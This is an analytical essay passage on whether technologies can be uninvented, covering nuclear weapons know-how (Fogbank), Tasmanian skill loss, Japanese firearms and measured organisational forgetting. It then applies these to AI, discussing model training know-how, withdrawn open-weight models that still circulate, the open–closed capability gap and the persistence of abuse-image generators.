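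The $69 million bill was about 3% of the $2.1 billion that NNSA estimated it spent on refurbishing warheads from 2003 to 2008. GAO thought better management might have avoided the delay. An earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, mainly because of poor management, so a delay alone does not show that skills were lost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington arms-reduction group, objected when a journalist used the W76 delay to argue that the American weapons complex was in technical decline.

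Fogbank is nevertheless a clear case of a rich state losing a skill it wanted to keep, in about twenty years, and then recovering it. The recovery was possible because NNSA still had working laboratories, old samples, a budget and a customer who insisted on delivery. A society that had given up all of these would have started from a much worse position. Fogbank was also not the last such problem, since GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) lists restarting dormant production among the risks to another warhead, the W80-4.

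### Designers who cannot test

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear weapons were more likely to be uninvented by accident than on purpose. They expected designers' judgement to fade after the United States stopped test explosions in 1992, as those who had seen tests retired. During an earlier three-year pause in testing, which began in 1958, staff came to trust their computer programs more, particularly as older colleagues left. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that staff had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of the weapons.

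The sociologist Benjamin Sims reassessed this prediction with Christopher Henke in *Repairing Credibility* (2012). They describe the laboratories' work after 1992 as a repair, in which supercomputer simulations and smaller experiments replaced test explosions as the basis for confidence in the weapons and for the designers' authority. On this account, weapons knowledge changed its form, and the people who hold it now have different skills from their predecessors but are no less expert. Sims works at Los Alamos, so his employer's reputation depends on the answer, though this alone is not evidence that he is wrong.

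The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) is more doubtful about the same effort. He found laboratories training a new generation to maintain devices they could not test, and design teams worried about how a new glue would affect an old weapon. Without a test explosion, it is hard to tell whether a repair has preserved the old ability or only people's confidence in it. Either way, the laboratories spent a great deal of money to avoid the break in practice that uninvention requires.

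### Whether abolition would last

People on both sides of the debate over abolishing nuclear weapons use the same evidence. Some supporters of abolition have suggested that disarmed states could still deter one another, because each could rebuild its arsenal in a crisis. Christopher Ford, then a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, attacked this idea in a 2010 paper that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes at length. He granted that nobody can erase the basic knowledge, but said that this knowledge has many levels. Experts told him that a workforce with no experience of building or testing today's American warheads might hardly be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably. But Foreign Policy In Focus, which is sympathetic to abolition, concludes from the same passage that if relearning is this hard, the survival of the knowledge is a weaker objection to disarmament than it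 seems.

The economist Thomas Schelling feared that countries that gave up nuclear weapons could rebuild them too easily. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he argued that perhaps a dozen disarmed countries would keep plans to rebuild at short notice and to attack each other's facilities first. Any crisis could set off a race to rearm, and whoever finished first could threaten or strike the others. He thought such a world would be more dangerous than one in which a few states kept secure arsenals.

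Schelling assumes that states keep teams in training and equipment ready after they disarm, so their skills never lapse, while Ford assumes that a generation has passed without such practice. They also have different weapons in mind. Ford asks whether a state could reproduce a compact, highly engineered missile warhead, but a frightened government might settle for something cruder, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that simpler weapons tolerate more error. Schelling is therefore probably right about the first years after abolition. Ford's argument becomes stronger with time, but only if governments stop paying people to stay in practice.

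Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, sets out what stopping would involve. He treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of people, factories, laws and ideas that somebody must continually hold together. Governments have to fund it, modernise its sites, recruit staff and persuade politicians that it is worth the money. To unmake it, a state has to break the links between four things:

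- materials, such as factories and equipment
- competencies, including the tacit skills of designers and production workers
- meanings, such as the belief that nuclear weapons bring safety or prestige
- institutions, the organisations and routines that keep the rest going

Ritchie borrows a scale of irreversibility from an earlier study by David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo, based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. The scale runs from a state that takes its weapons apart but keeps the components to one that gives up the weapons and all means of producing them. Ritchie extends it to include limits on nuclear power stations, because a country with a civilian nuclear industry or nuclear submarines has a head start in rearming. He argues that disarmament would be harder to reverse if a state also gave up nuclear power, but does not claim that it must do so.

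He concedes that no point on the scale guarantees permanent disarmament. A state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed. He also calls his analysis speculative, because no long-established nuclear power has disarmed, although South Africa, which dismantled a small arsenal, comes close. He and Bostrom can therefore agree that nuclear weapons will always be possible. But an arsenal lasts only as long as somebody maintains it, and people who call an invention permanent often mean both the possibility and the arsenal.

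### Tasmania

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that people in Tasmania had lost skills without noticing for a long time, which nobody did in the nuclear case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both practices disappear from the archaeological record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand people living there had one of the simplest toolkits that anthropologists have described.

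In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their teacher, a few do better, and the best of these becomes the teacher of the next generation. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, so it is larger for harder skills. β measures how much learners vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who surpasses the teacher, so the average rises with N.

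In a group of 4,000 with β equal to 1, average skill rises by about 0.87 a generation if α is 8 and falls by about 0.13 if α is 9. In the second case, the skill slowly degrades even though everyone is still trying to learn it. If the group shrinks to 1,000, it begins to lose the easier skill too. A group needs about 1,700 people to maintain a skill with an α of 8 and about 4,500 for one with an α of 9. Writing and good teaching make α smaller, and α is zero for a computer file because it copies exactly.

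The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends mainly on their surroundings, including how risky their food supply is, and that Tasmanian tools suited Tasmanian conditions. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that neither the archaeological nor the ethnographic evidence supports the general claim that population size drives cultural complexity. They also questioned whether people learn by copying the best performer. Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for the same effort.

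The equation shows only that a loss of this kind is possible. Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any Tasmanian skill, and an abandoned fishing ground looks much the same to an archaeologist whether people forgot how to fish or decided it was not worth the effort.

### Japanese firearms

People can also give up a technology they still remember. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck with Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece, mentions the physicist Edward Teller's proposal to dig harbours with hydrogen bombs. The idea is still documented, but nobody uses it. However, it never had much support. Japan is a more interesting case because its armies used guns on a very large scale by the late sixteenth century.

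Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan adopted firearms and then turned away from them. Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths began copying them. According to a Japanese chronicle, the first smith could not finish a working copy until a foreign smith arrived the next year and showed him how, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect. Within a few decades, Perrin thought, guns were more common in Japan than anywhere else in the world. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early 1600s, the government concentrated gunsmiths in a few places, required licences for their work and ordered fewer and fewer guns. The samurai, a large warrior class, preferred swords, which marked their rank. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a society can give up a weapon it has mastered.

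Historians of Japan have disputed nearly every part of this account. Conrad Totman pointed out in a review that the wars had ended, so the country needed fewer weapons of any kind, and that the lords kept guns in their armouries. David Howell has since written that farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. The government controlled guns, and gunsmiths made few improvements for two centuries, but saying that the Japanese gave guns up is an exaggeration.

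Guns in Japan declined mostly in importance, because the country was at peace and there was little fighting. Guns and the skill to make them remained available. The decline also depended on the government's strict limits on foreign contact. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese leaders saw how far behind their weapons were, and by the civil war of 1868 both sides were fighting with modern imported rifles. So Japan is weak evidence that a society can lose a technology, and better evidence that a powerful government can keep one marginal as long as no rival forces it to change.

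### Losses that left no record

Known cases probably understate how often skills have died out, because later people do not know about skills that left neither a text nor a durable product. The Byzantine weapon Greek fire is a famous lost technology because chroniclers described its effects but nobody preserved the recipe. Fogbank is public knowledge largely because the delay affected an expensive programme and Congress had asked for an audit, whereas a company that forgets how to make an old component usually buys a different one without telling anyone.

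Selection also makes loss look more common than it is. Writers choose Tasmania, Japan and Greek fire because the stories are surprising, and few write about the thousands of techniques passed down without incident. Nobody has a complete list of technologies from which to calculate what share disappear or how long they last. The cases can show how a loss happens, but not how likely it is. Measured rates of forgetting among workers and organisations are more useful for estimating that likelihood.

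The time it took to invent a technology is also a poor guide to how long it would take to reinvent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that before 1945 the Soviet government doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify a huge effort. After Hiroshima it gave the work top priority. The British test of 1952 weakened a belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb, and the Chinese test of 1964 did the same for poorer countries. Later teams also knew which methods had worked, so they did not have to try as many at once. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, though France took eight.

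This advantage would survive the loss of nearly everything else. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools, which industrial societies had long forgotten how to do, although they can't be sure they strike the stone as the original makers did. They had ancient tools to compare with their own, and they knew that somebody had once succeeded.

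## Measured forgetting, and the know-how needed to train AI models

Archaeologists rarely know how fast a skill faded, but manufacturers keep records of how much they build and how many hours it takes. Economists have used such records since the 1930s to measure how much workers improve with practice. More recently, they have measured how much of that improvement disappears when production slows.

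### How economists measure forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that aircraft makers needed less labour per plane the more planes they built. His estimates led engineers to expect a saving of about 20% each time total output doubled. This learning curve gives a plane built ten years ago the same weight as one built last month. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, instead allowed experience to decay. Later studies adopted their approach, in which the stock of experience changes from month to month like this:

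E(t) = δ·E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E is the stock of experience, q is the number of units built in the month, and δ (delta) is the retention rate, the share of the old stock that carries over. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing. The labour needed for one unit then falls as the stock rises:

L = A·E^(−b)

A is a constant, and b measures how strongly experience saves labour.

Economists can't observe E directly, so they use monthly output and the hours spent on each unit to find the values of δ and b that best reproduce those hours. This is hard when output is steady, because the stock settles at q/(1−δ), which for a δ of 0.96 is 25 months' worth of production. The hours then level off much as they would if workers had run out of things to learn. Forgetting shows up clearly only when production rises and falls.

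### Ships and aircraft

Argote and her colleagues studied American shipyards of the Second World War and concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. The writer César Hidalgo, quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would keep between 3% and 14% of its knowledge.

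The economist Lanier Benkard had more detailed data on the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. His paper *Learning and Forgetting* uses data from Lockheed on the labour hours for each of 238 planes, out of the 250 built. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. The hours per plane fell until the 112th, which took 226,000, about a sixth as many as the first. Then they rose again, although Lockheed kept building planes. An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but the whole series badly, while a curve that includes forgetting fits both the fall and the later rise.

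Benkard estimates δ at 0.96 a month. A factory that builds nothing new would therefore keep 0.96^12, or 61%, of its experience after a year and 0.96^60, or about 9%, after five years. His estimate for b is 0.63, so the next plane would take about 36% more labour than before after a one-year halt, and nearly five times as much after a five-year halt. The equation describes a rise in the labour needed, but the factory could still build the plane, so even forgetting this rapid falls well short of uninvention.

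The economist Peter Thompson went back to the shipyards with records from the US National Archives. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reports rates of forgetting "much smaller than previously reported", which may well be zero. Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3% to 6% a month, which is hard to reconcile with a possible zero, and Thompson is the better authority on his own results. The estimates lead to very different predictions for a factory that stops:

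| Estimate | Loss per month | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, shipyards (Hidalgo's figure) | 15–25% | 3–14% | under 0.01% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 9% |
| Thompson, shipyards (Hidalgo's figure) | 3–6% | 48–69% | 2–16% |
| Thompson, shipyards (lowest case) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The two shipyard studies differ mainly because Thompson's records let him control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a less familiar ship needs more hours even if nobody has forgotten anything, and a model that omits the switch may count those extra hours as forgetting. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) had already found that estimates of learning in these yards changed with better data on equipment, and that the yards had gained some of their speed by letting quality fall. If new machines and careless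 work explain part of the improvement, workers had learned less than the drop in hours implies, and so had less to forget.

Product changes also matter in the aircraft study. In 1978 Lockheed began building a shorter version of the L-1011. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience with one version carried over to the other, and that the first of the new planes took about 25% more labour than an old one would have. If he ignores the differences between versions, his estimate of δ drops from 0.960 to 0.952.

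Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think that even Benkard's rate is too high. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they could explain the rising costs of the company's MD-80 very well without organisational forgetting. Their explanation was parts shortages, strikes and the grounding of aircraft already in service, which can lead airlines to take parts from unfinished planes. When they applied a similar model to the L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had found, although they lacked data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a proxy.

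They also point out that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. This is weaker evidence, because a three-month stoppage at Benkard's rate of forgetting would raise labour needs by only about 8%. Benkard tested for an effect of the 1977 Lockheed strike and found none worth including. But he did not have their variable for parts shortages, so 4% a month is probably best read as an upper estimate for the L-1011.

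An organisation can also lose know-how when skilled workers leave, even if no individual worker forgets anything. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) studied records of ambulance crews who treated injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They could follow individual paramedics, which let them separate the effect of departures from that of fading skills. Departures contributed twice as much to organisational forgetting as fading skills did.

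This affects how well such estimates can predict uninvention. A paramedic who leaves one company may join another, so Mississippi may keep skills that the first company loses. If turnover also explains much of the forgetting in factories, the measured rates overstate how fast a society loses a skill, at least while other employers still use it. That no longer applies when the whole industry closes, because departing workers have nowhere left to practise.

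### Running a model and training a new one

People who have a model's weights can run it without knowing how its developer produced them. The program they need can be very short. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one for models built like Meta's Llama 2, in about 700 lines of C, a programming language from the 1970s. When file formats and software libraries go out of use, a competent programmer could write a new program from a description of the model's structure, which developers usually publish with the weights. For the weights file, δ is 1 as long as somebody keeps a copy.

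Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the American bomb, but the Soviet team still had to build one. Someone who steals a model file doesn't have to train the model, because the file is the finished product, and can then make more copies of it.

Training a new model is much more like building an aircraft. The team has to collect and clean the data, choose hundreds of settings, keep thousands of chips working together and notice when something is going wrong. Small trials only partly prepare a team, since some faults appear only in large runs. In 2022 Meta published its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Hardware failures had forced the engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights.

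Software has since taken over some of this work. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, but that its staff had to intervene significantly only three times, with software handling the rest. A laboratory that kept this software through a long pause would need fewer people with experience of failing chips, but it would still need people who could rewrite the software for the chips on sale by then.

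### How much of the know-how is written down

Developers vary greatly in how much they publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Most developers of open-weight models at least describe their methods. A few publish nearly everything. Since 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has released the weights, data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Anyone with enough compute can repeat that work, and the instructions are as easy to copy as the weights. But they describe how to train OLMo, which is less capable than the leading closed models.

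Publication can also lag behind practice. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this. The omission is not surprising, since system cards mainly cover a model's abilities and risks, but a later engineer with only the official documents would not know the work had been done this way.

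The time rivals take to reproduce a method that its inventor keeps private is another measure of how much know-how has spread. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but hid most of the model's reasoning from users and did not publish the training recipe. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a report on its method, including two approaches that had failed. Laboratories often keep such failures private, although knowing about them can save a newcomer months.

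DeepSeek had experienced staff and a strong model of its own to build on, and it knew from o1 that the approach worked. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The four months therefore show how quickly one active laboratory can catch up with another, but not how long it would take to start again after ten years in which no one had trained a large model.

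Open-weight models still follow closed ones closely in 2026, and reproducing older models is becoming automatic. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project by the company Prime Intellect that used AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves by writing and running programs. The agents searched for faster ways to train a language model at about the level of GPT-2, a leading model in 2019. Prime Intellect reports that they beat the best human recipe, although they started with code that people had already published and refined.

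### Whether models store the know-how

If AI agents can do the engineering, a released model might preserve some of the skill needed to build its successors. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, since people cannot learn to make a warhead from one in storage.

In one of the more demanding tests, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how far developers can control the personalities of language models. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike the data it was trained on. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, additional credit for renting chips, and internet access. The original authors then graded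 the results as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People had to repair one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, but they did none of the experimental work. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to run into errors they could not resolve.

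The research itself was poor. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had started with, but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers caught many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

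Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the failures matter less for relearning a lost skill than for inventing a new one. Someone trying to train a model as good as a known old one can compare the two at every stage. Relearning is therefore closer to the measurable tasks that agents already do well, such as training a GPT-2-level model faster, than to choosing a hypothesis and deciding whether it has failed. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a clear measure.

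There are better reasons to doubt that a model file contains the know-how to train its successors. The agents could use the whole internet, including current documentation and other people's code, so the experiments do not show how much they could have done with only what was in their weights. The experiments also used only hundreds of hours of chip time, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run needs, so an agent's ability to repair four rented machines does not show that it can manage a run of that size. A model also cannot pass on something its makers never knew, such as the role of the impurity in Fogbank.

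### What people could and could not uninvent

Suppose governments stopped all training of large models for five years. Nobody has measured δ for AI laboratories, but if Benkard's 0.96 applied to them, they would keep about 9% of their practical experience. Some of what they kept would no longer apply, because chips and software would have changed. Only 70% of experience carried over between two versions of the same aircraft, so the loss between generations of computing hardware could easily be larger. But published recipes and saved programs would not decay, and agents could do some of the work that inexperienced staff could not. A frontier laboratory would probably restart slowly and make expensive mistakes, but it would not have to reinvent the field.

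The halt would not directly affect models already released. If one of these models can help a beginner with a dangerous task, it could still do so after people forgot how to train such models, because running a model doesn't require knowing how to train one.

People could more plausibly uninvent a capability that exists only in closed models. Its developers could delete the weights, and if they had never published the method and their staff moved on to other work, the remaining know-how could fade. But one company could not uninvent a capability alone while its rivals were still training models, as OpenAI's experience with o1 suggests. All the leading laboratories would have to stop at about the same time and stay stopped for years. Losing the supply of advanced chips could end frontier training much sooner than forgetting would.

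## Records of released models: copies, use and rank

A company that keeps its weights private can delete them. Some developers have tried to take back models that other people had already downloaded. The best-known cases are Meta's LLaMA, Microsoft's WizardLM-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Withdrawn models that still circulate

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to all four models on the message board 4chan. Another person suggested adding the link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, and some copies came down. But in 2025 an account called huggyllama was still offering all four models on Hugging Face, with a note asking people to download them only if Meta had approved their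 applications.

In July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published the somewhat better Llama 2 and let nearly anyone download it. If Meta would have done this anyway, the leak gave the public a somewhat weaker model four and a half months earlier. But the leak may have influenced Meta's decision by showing how much outsiders would do with the weights, in which case its effect was larger.

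In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day. They said they had forgotten a required test of how readily the model produces abusive text. By then other people had downloaded it, and its licence allowed them to pass it on, so copies soon appeared under other names. Microsoft never republished the model. More than a year later, OpenRouter, which sells online access to hundreds of models, still listed the largest version, so people could use it without a machine that could run it.

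Runway, a New York company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. A year later, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public list of image links that the developers of Stable Diffusion had used for training. He recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing versions of the model that lacked added safeguards. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face without explanation in August 2024, and other people uploaded copies within days.

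Those copies became popular. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) ranked the models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. The repository stable-diffusion-v1-5 came second, with 2.4% of downloads, and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive came fifth, with 1.1%. Judging by their names and dates, both are copies of the 2022 model. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which came first with 2.8%.

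All three models were already popular when their developers tried to remove them, so they are weak evidence about less popular models. Of the 1.88 million models that Longpre and colleagues found on Hugging Face, more than a million had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together these accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads. If an owner deletes one of these models, there may be no other copy, and probably nobody will notice. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, but this count leaves out repositories that owners had already deleted and copies on private disks.

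Popular models are more likely to stay available after a takedown because other people repackage them. Among recent models, lmstudio-community, a group that converts other developers' models into formats that suit personal computers, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek was second with 9.6%. Every conversion creates another copy outside the original developer's control. Taking a model down is therefore most likely to work in the first hours, or for a specialised model that few people want. A takedown could matter for a dangerous scientific tool with a few dozen users, though one determined user with a copy would be enough to defeat it.

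### What download counts leave out

A surviving copy of a model matters little if nobody runs it. Hugging Face records downloads, but automated software makes many of them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small Meta model from 2022 whenever its developers run certain tests, and nobody uses that copy for anything else. Even after counting at most one download per user per day, Longpre and colleagues found far more downloads of models from before 2023 than they thought real use could explain.

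To solve this, they counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. This is a sensible way to see which new models are popular, but it removes nearly all the evidence about old ones. It also treats a new copy of an old model as new, which is how Stable Diffusion 1.5 got into a ranking of recent releases. Some downloads of the two copies may also come from old software, since programs written for the 2022 model have to fetch it from somewhere.

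Özcan and colleagues used Hugging Face's list of the most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025. Five of the top ten were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which suggests rapid turnover. The other five, however, were older or less advanced. Download counts include automatic traffic, so nobody can tell from the list how many people were using those five.

Download counts can also understate use. Someone who downloaded LLaMA in March 2023 and has run it every day since counts as one download. Nobody has a reliable figure for old models' share of actual use, and the available data mostly miss the people who would be hardest to stop, those who keep their own copy and tell nobody.

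### How quickly users move on

OpenRouter can measure use more directly because it handles each request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Its authors, from OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, saw when and how much people used each model, but not what those people wrote.

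By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. A year earlier, two DeepSeek models had accounted for more than half of open-weight use. After the middle of 2025, new models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss took large shares within weeks of release, and by the end of the year no open model had more than about a quarter of open-weight use. Aubakirova and colleagues observe that open models tend to lose share when their developers stop updating them.

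Aubakirova and colleagues also followed groups of customers who started using a model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly. Two of the most loyal groups, which adopted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet around the time of their release, still had about 40% of their members five months later. They think people stay when a model is the first to solve a problem they have, because they then build their systems around it. Some customers who left DeepSeek's models came back later, apparently after trying the alternatives.

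Old models still got a little use. GPT-4, released in 2023, was still sold through OpenRouter, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about two years newer, processed about 2,000 times as much text. GPT-4 also cost about 17 times as much per token, so users had a reason besides its age to avoid it.

The OpenRouter data support the view that released models quickly lose importance. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a name in their code, which is easier than switching when a program is built around a model file on the user's own machine. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that people often run small models themselves, and OpenRouter has no record of that use. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's figures but judged its users and selection of models too limited. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses OpenRouter's data on the ten most used open models each month, and a model drops out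 of such data when it falls to eleventh place, however many people still use it.

People also choose models for reasons other than quality. More than half of the tokens in open models went to role-play, such as interactive stories, which Aubakirova and colleagues attribute partly to weaker content filters. Some users may prefer an old model that refuses nothing to a better one that refuses some requests. A fraudster whose current model already writes convincing messages might also keep using it, since switching would save him nothing and he would do it only if the new model earned him more.

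### The gap between open and closed models

Old models also lose rank, which is easier to measure than their use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. If the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one it was catching up with, the gap rose to six months. The open models trailed by about eight ECI points.

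Some waits were longer than the average. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 in Epoch's table. No open model in the table beat that until Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 16 months later. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the open model Kimi K2.6 passed it about eight months later, in April 2026.

Even four months may understate the lag. Epoch notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that some companies hosting open models run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb,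 2026) uses a different index and finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The lag also depends on the task. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture and six to seven for attacking software.

On any of these estimates, a released model is soon out of date, and its successor is usually another open model. The scores in Epoch AI's table for some leading open-weight models rise steadily:

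| Open-weight model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 118.0 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 122.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 |

Even if Meta had recovered every copy of LLaMA, anyone who wanted a model that good could now download dozens of better ones. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, from April 2024, scores 117.0 against 109.7 for the largest LLaMA, and has about a seventeenth as many weights, so it needs a much smaller machine. When newer models surpass an old one, that fixed level of capability usually becomes easier to obtain, as Toner would expect. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models stay in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep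 unlocking more valuable tasks, but once an open model can do a given task, the cost of that task drops dramatically.

The lag also helps to estimate λ, the rate at which people find substitutes, which Commey's model of withholding requires. Someone who only waits for the next open model has a λ of 3 a year if the wait averages four months, and 1.5 if it averages eight. Both are well above Commey's baseline of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, and even further above the near-zero rate for casual misusers, who can download a published model as easily as anyone. On these figures, a single laboratory that withholds a model of general ability delays everyone by months. The estimate is less reliable for a specific dangerous skill, because the next open model might match the withheld one's overall score without having that skill.

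It also assumes that other developers keep publishing. Meta, which did more than any other Western company to popularise open weights, kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, and Alibaba offers some of its best Qwen models only as a paid service. If all developers stopped publishing, no newer models would replace the files already in circulation, so particular old releases would matter much more.

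### GPT-2, a danger that faded

GPT-2 is the best example of a released model becoming irrelevant. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version of 1.5 billion weights, fearing that people would use it to produce convincing fake news. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. As The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts, the feared harms had not appeared by then, probably in part because alternatives already existed.

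Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was not particularly useful because others could so easily replicate the work, though she thought it might set a useful precedent. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in a day for $672.

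GPT-2 is still on Hugging Face, and anyone can run it on an ordinary laptop. But a spammer has no reason to, because newer free models write far better. People who expect diffusion to fade have cases like this in mind.

The example has two weaknesses, however. GPT-2 is obsolete because better text generators replaced it, so the capability that OpenAI feared, cheap and plausible fake text, is more widely available than ever. GPT-2's retirement did not reduce any harm from such text. OpenAI also said when it released the full model that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests that GPT-2 was never very dangerous and so can't show how long a real danger takes to fade.

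### Abuse imagery, a harm that does not depend on rank

Sexual images of real people, including children, are the strongest evidence on the other side. The harm to the person depicted does not depend on how the image generator ranks against newer ones, and victims cannot protect themselves with anything like a software update.

Offenders have also had a reason to keep using old models. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Many users disliked the result and stayed with version 1.5, which was only a month older. The new version was not a substitute for them because it lacked something they wanted. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images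 of child sexual abuse.

The usual modification is a LoRA, a small file that adjusts a model's output without changing the original weights. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that people can quickly make a LoRA on an ordinary computer from a few pictures of one person. Because the files are small and work offline, they are very hard to remove once they spread. In December 2025 the charity's analysts examined one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, and found 202 models on offer, some made to imitate known victims.

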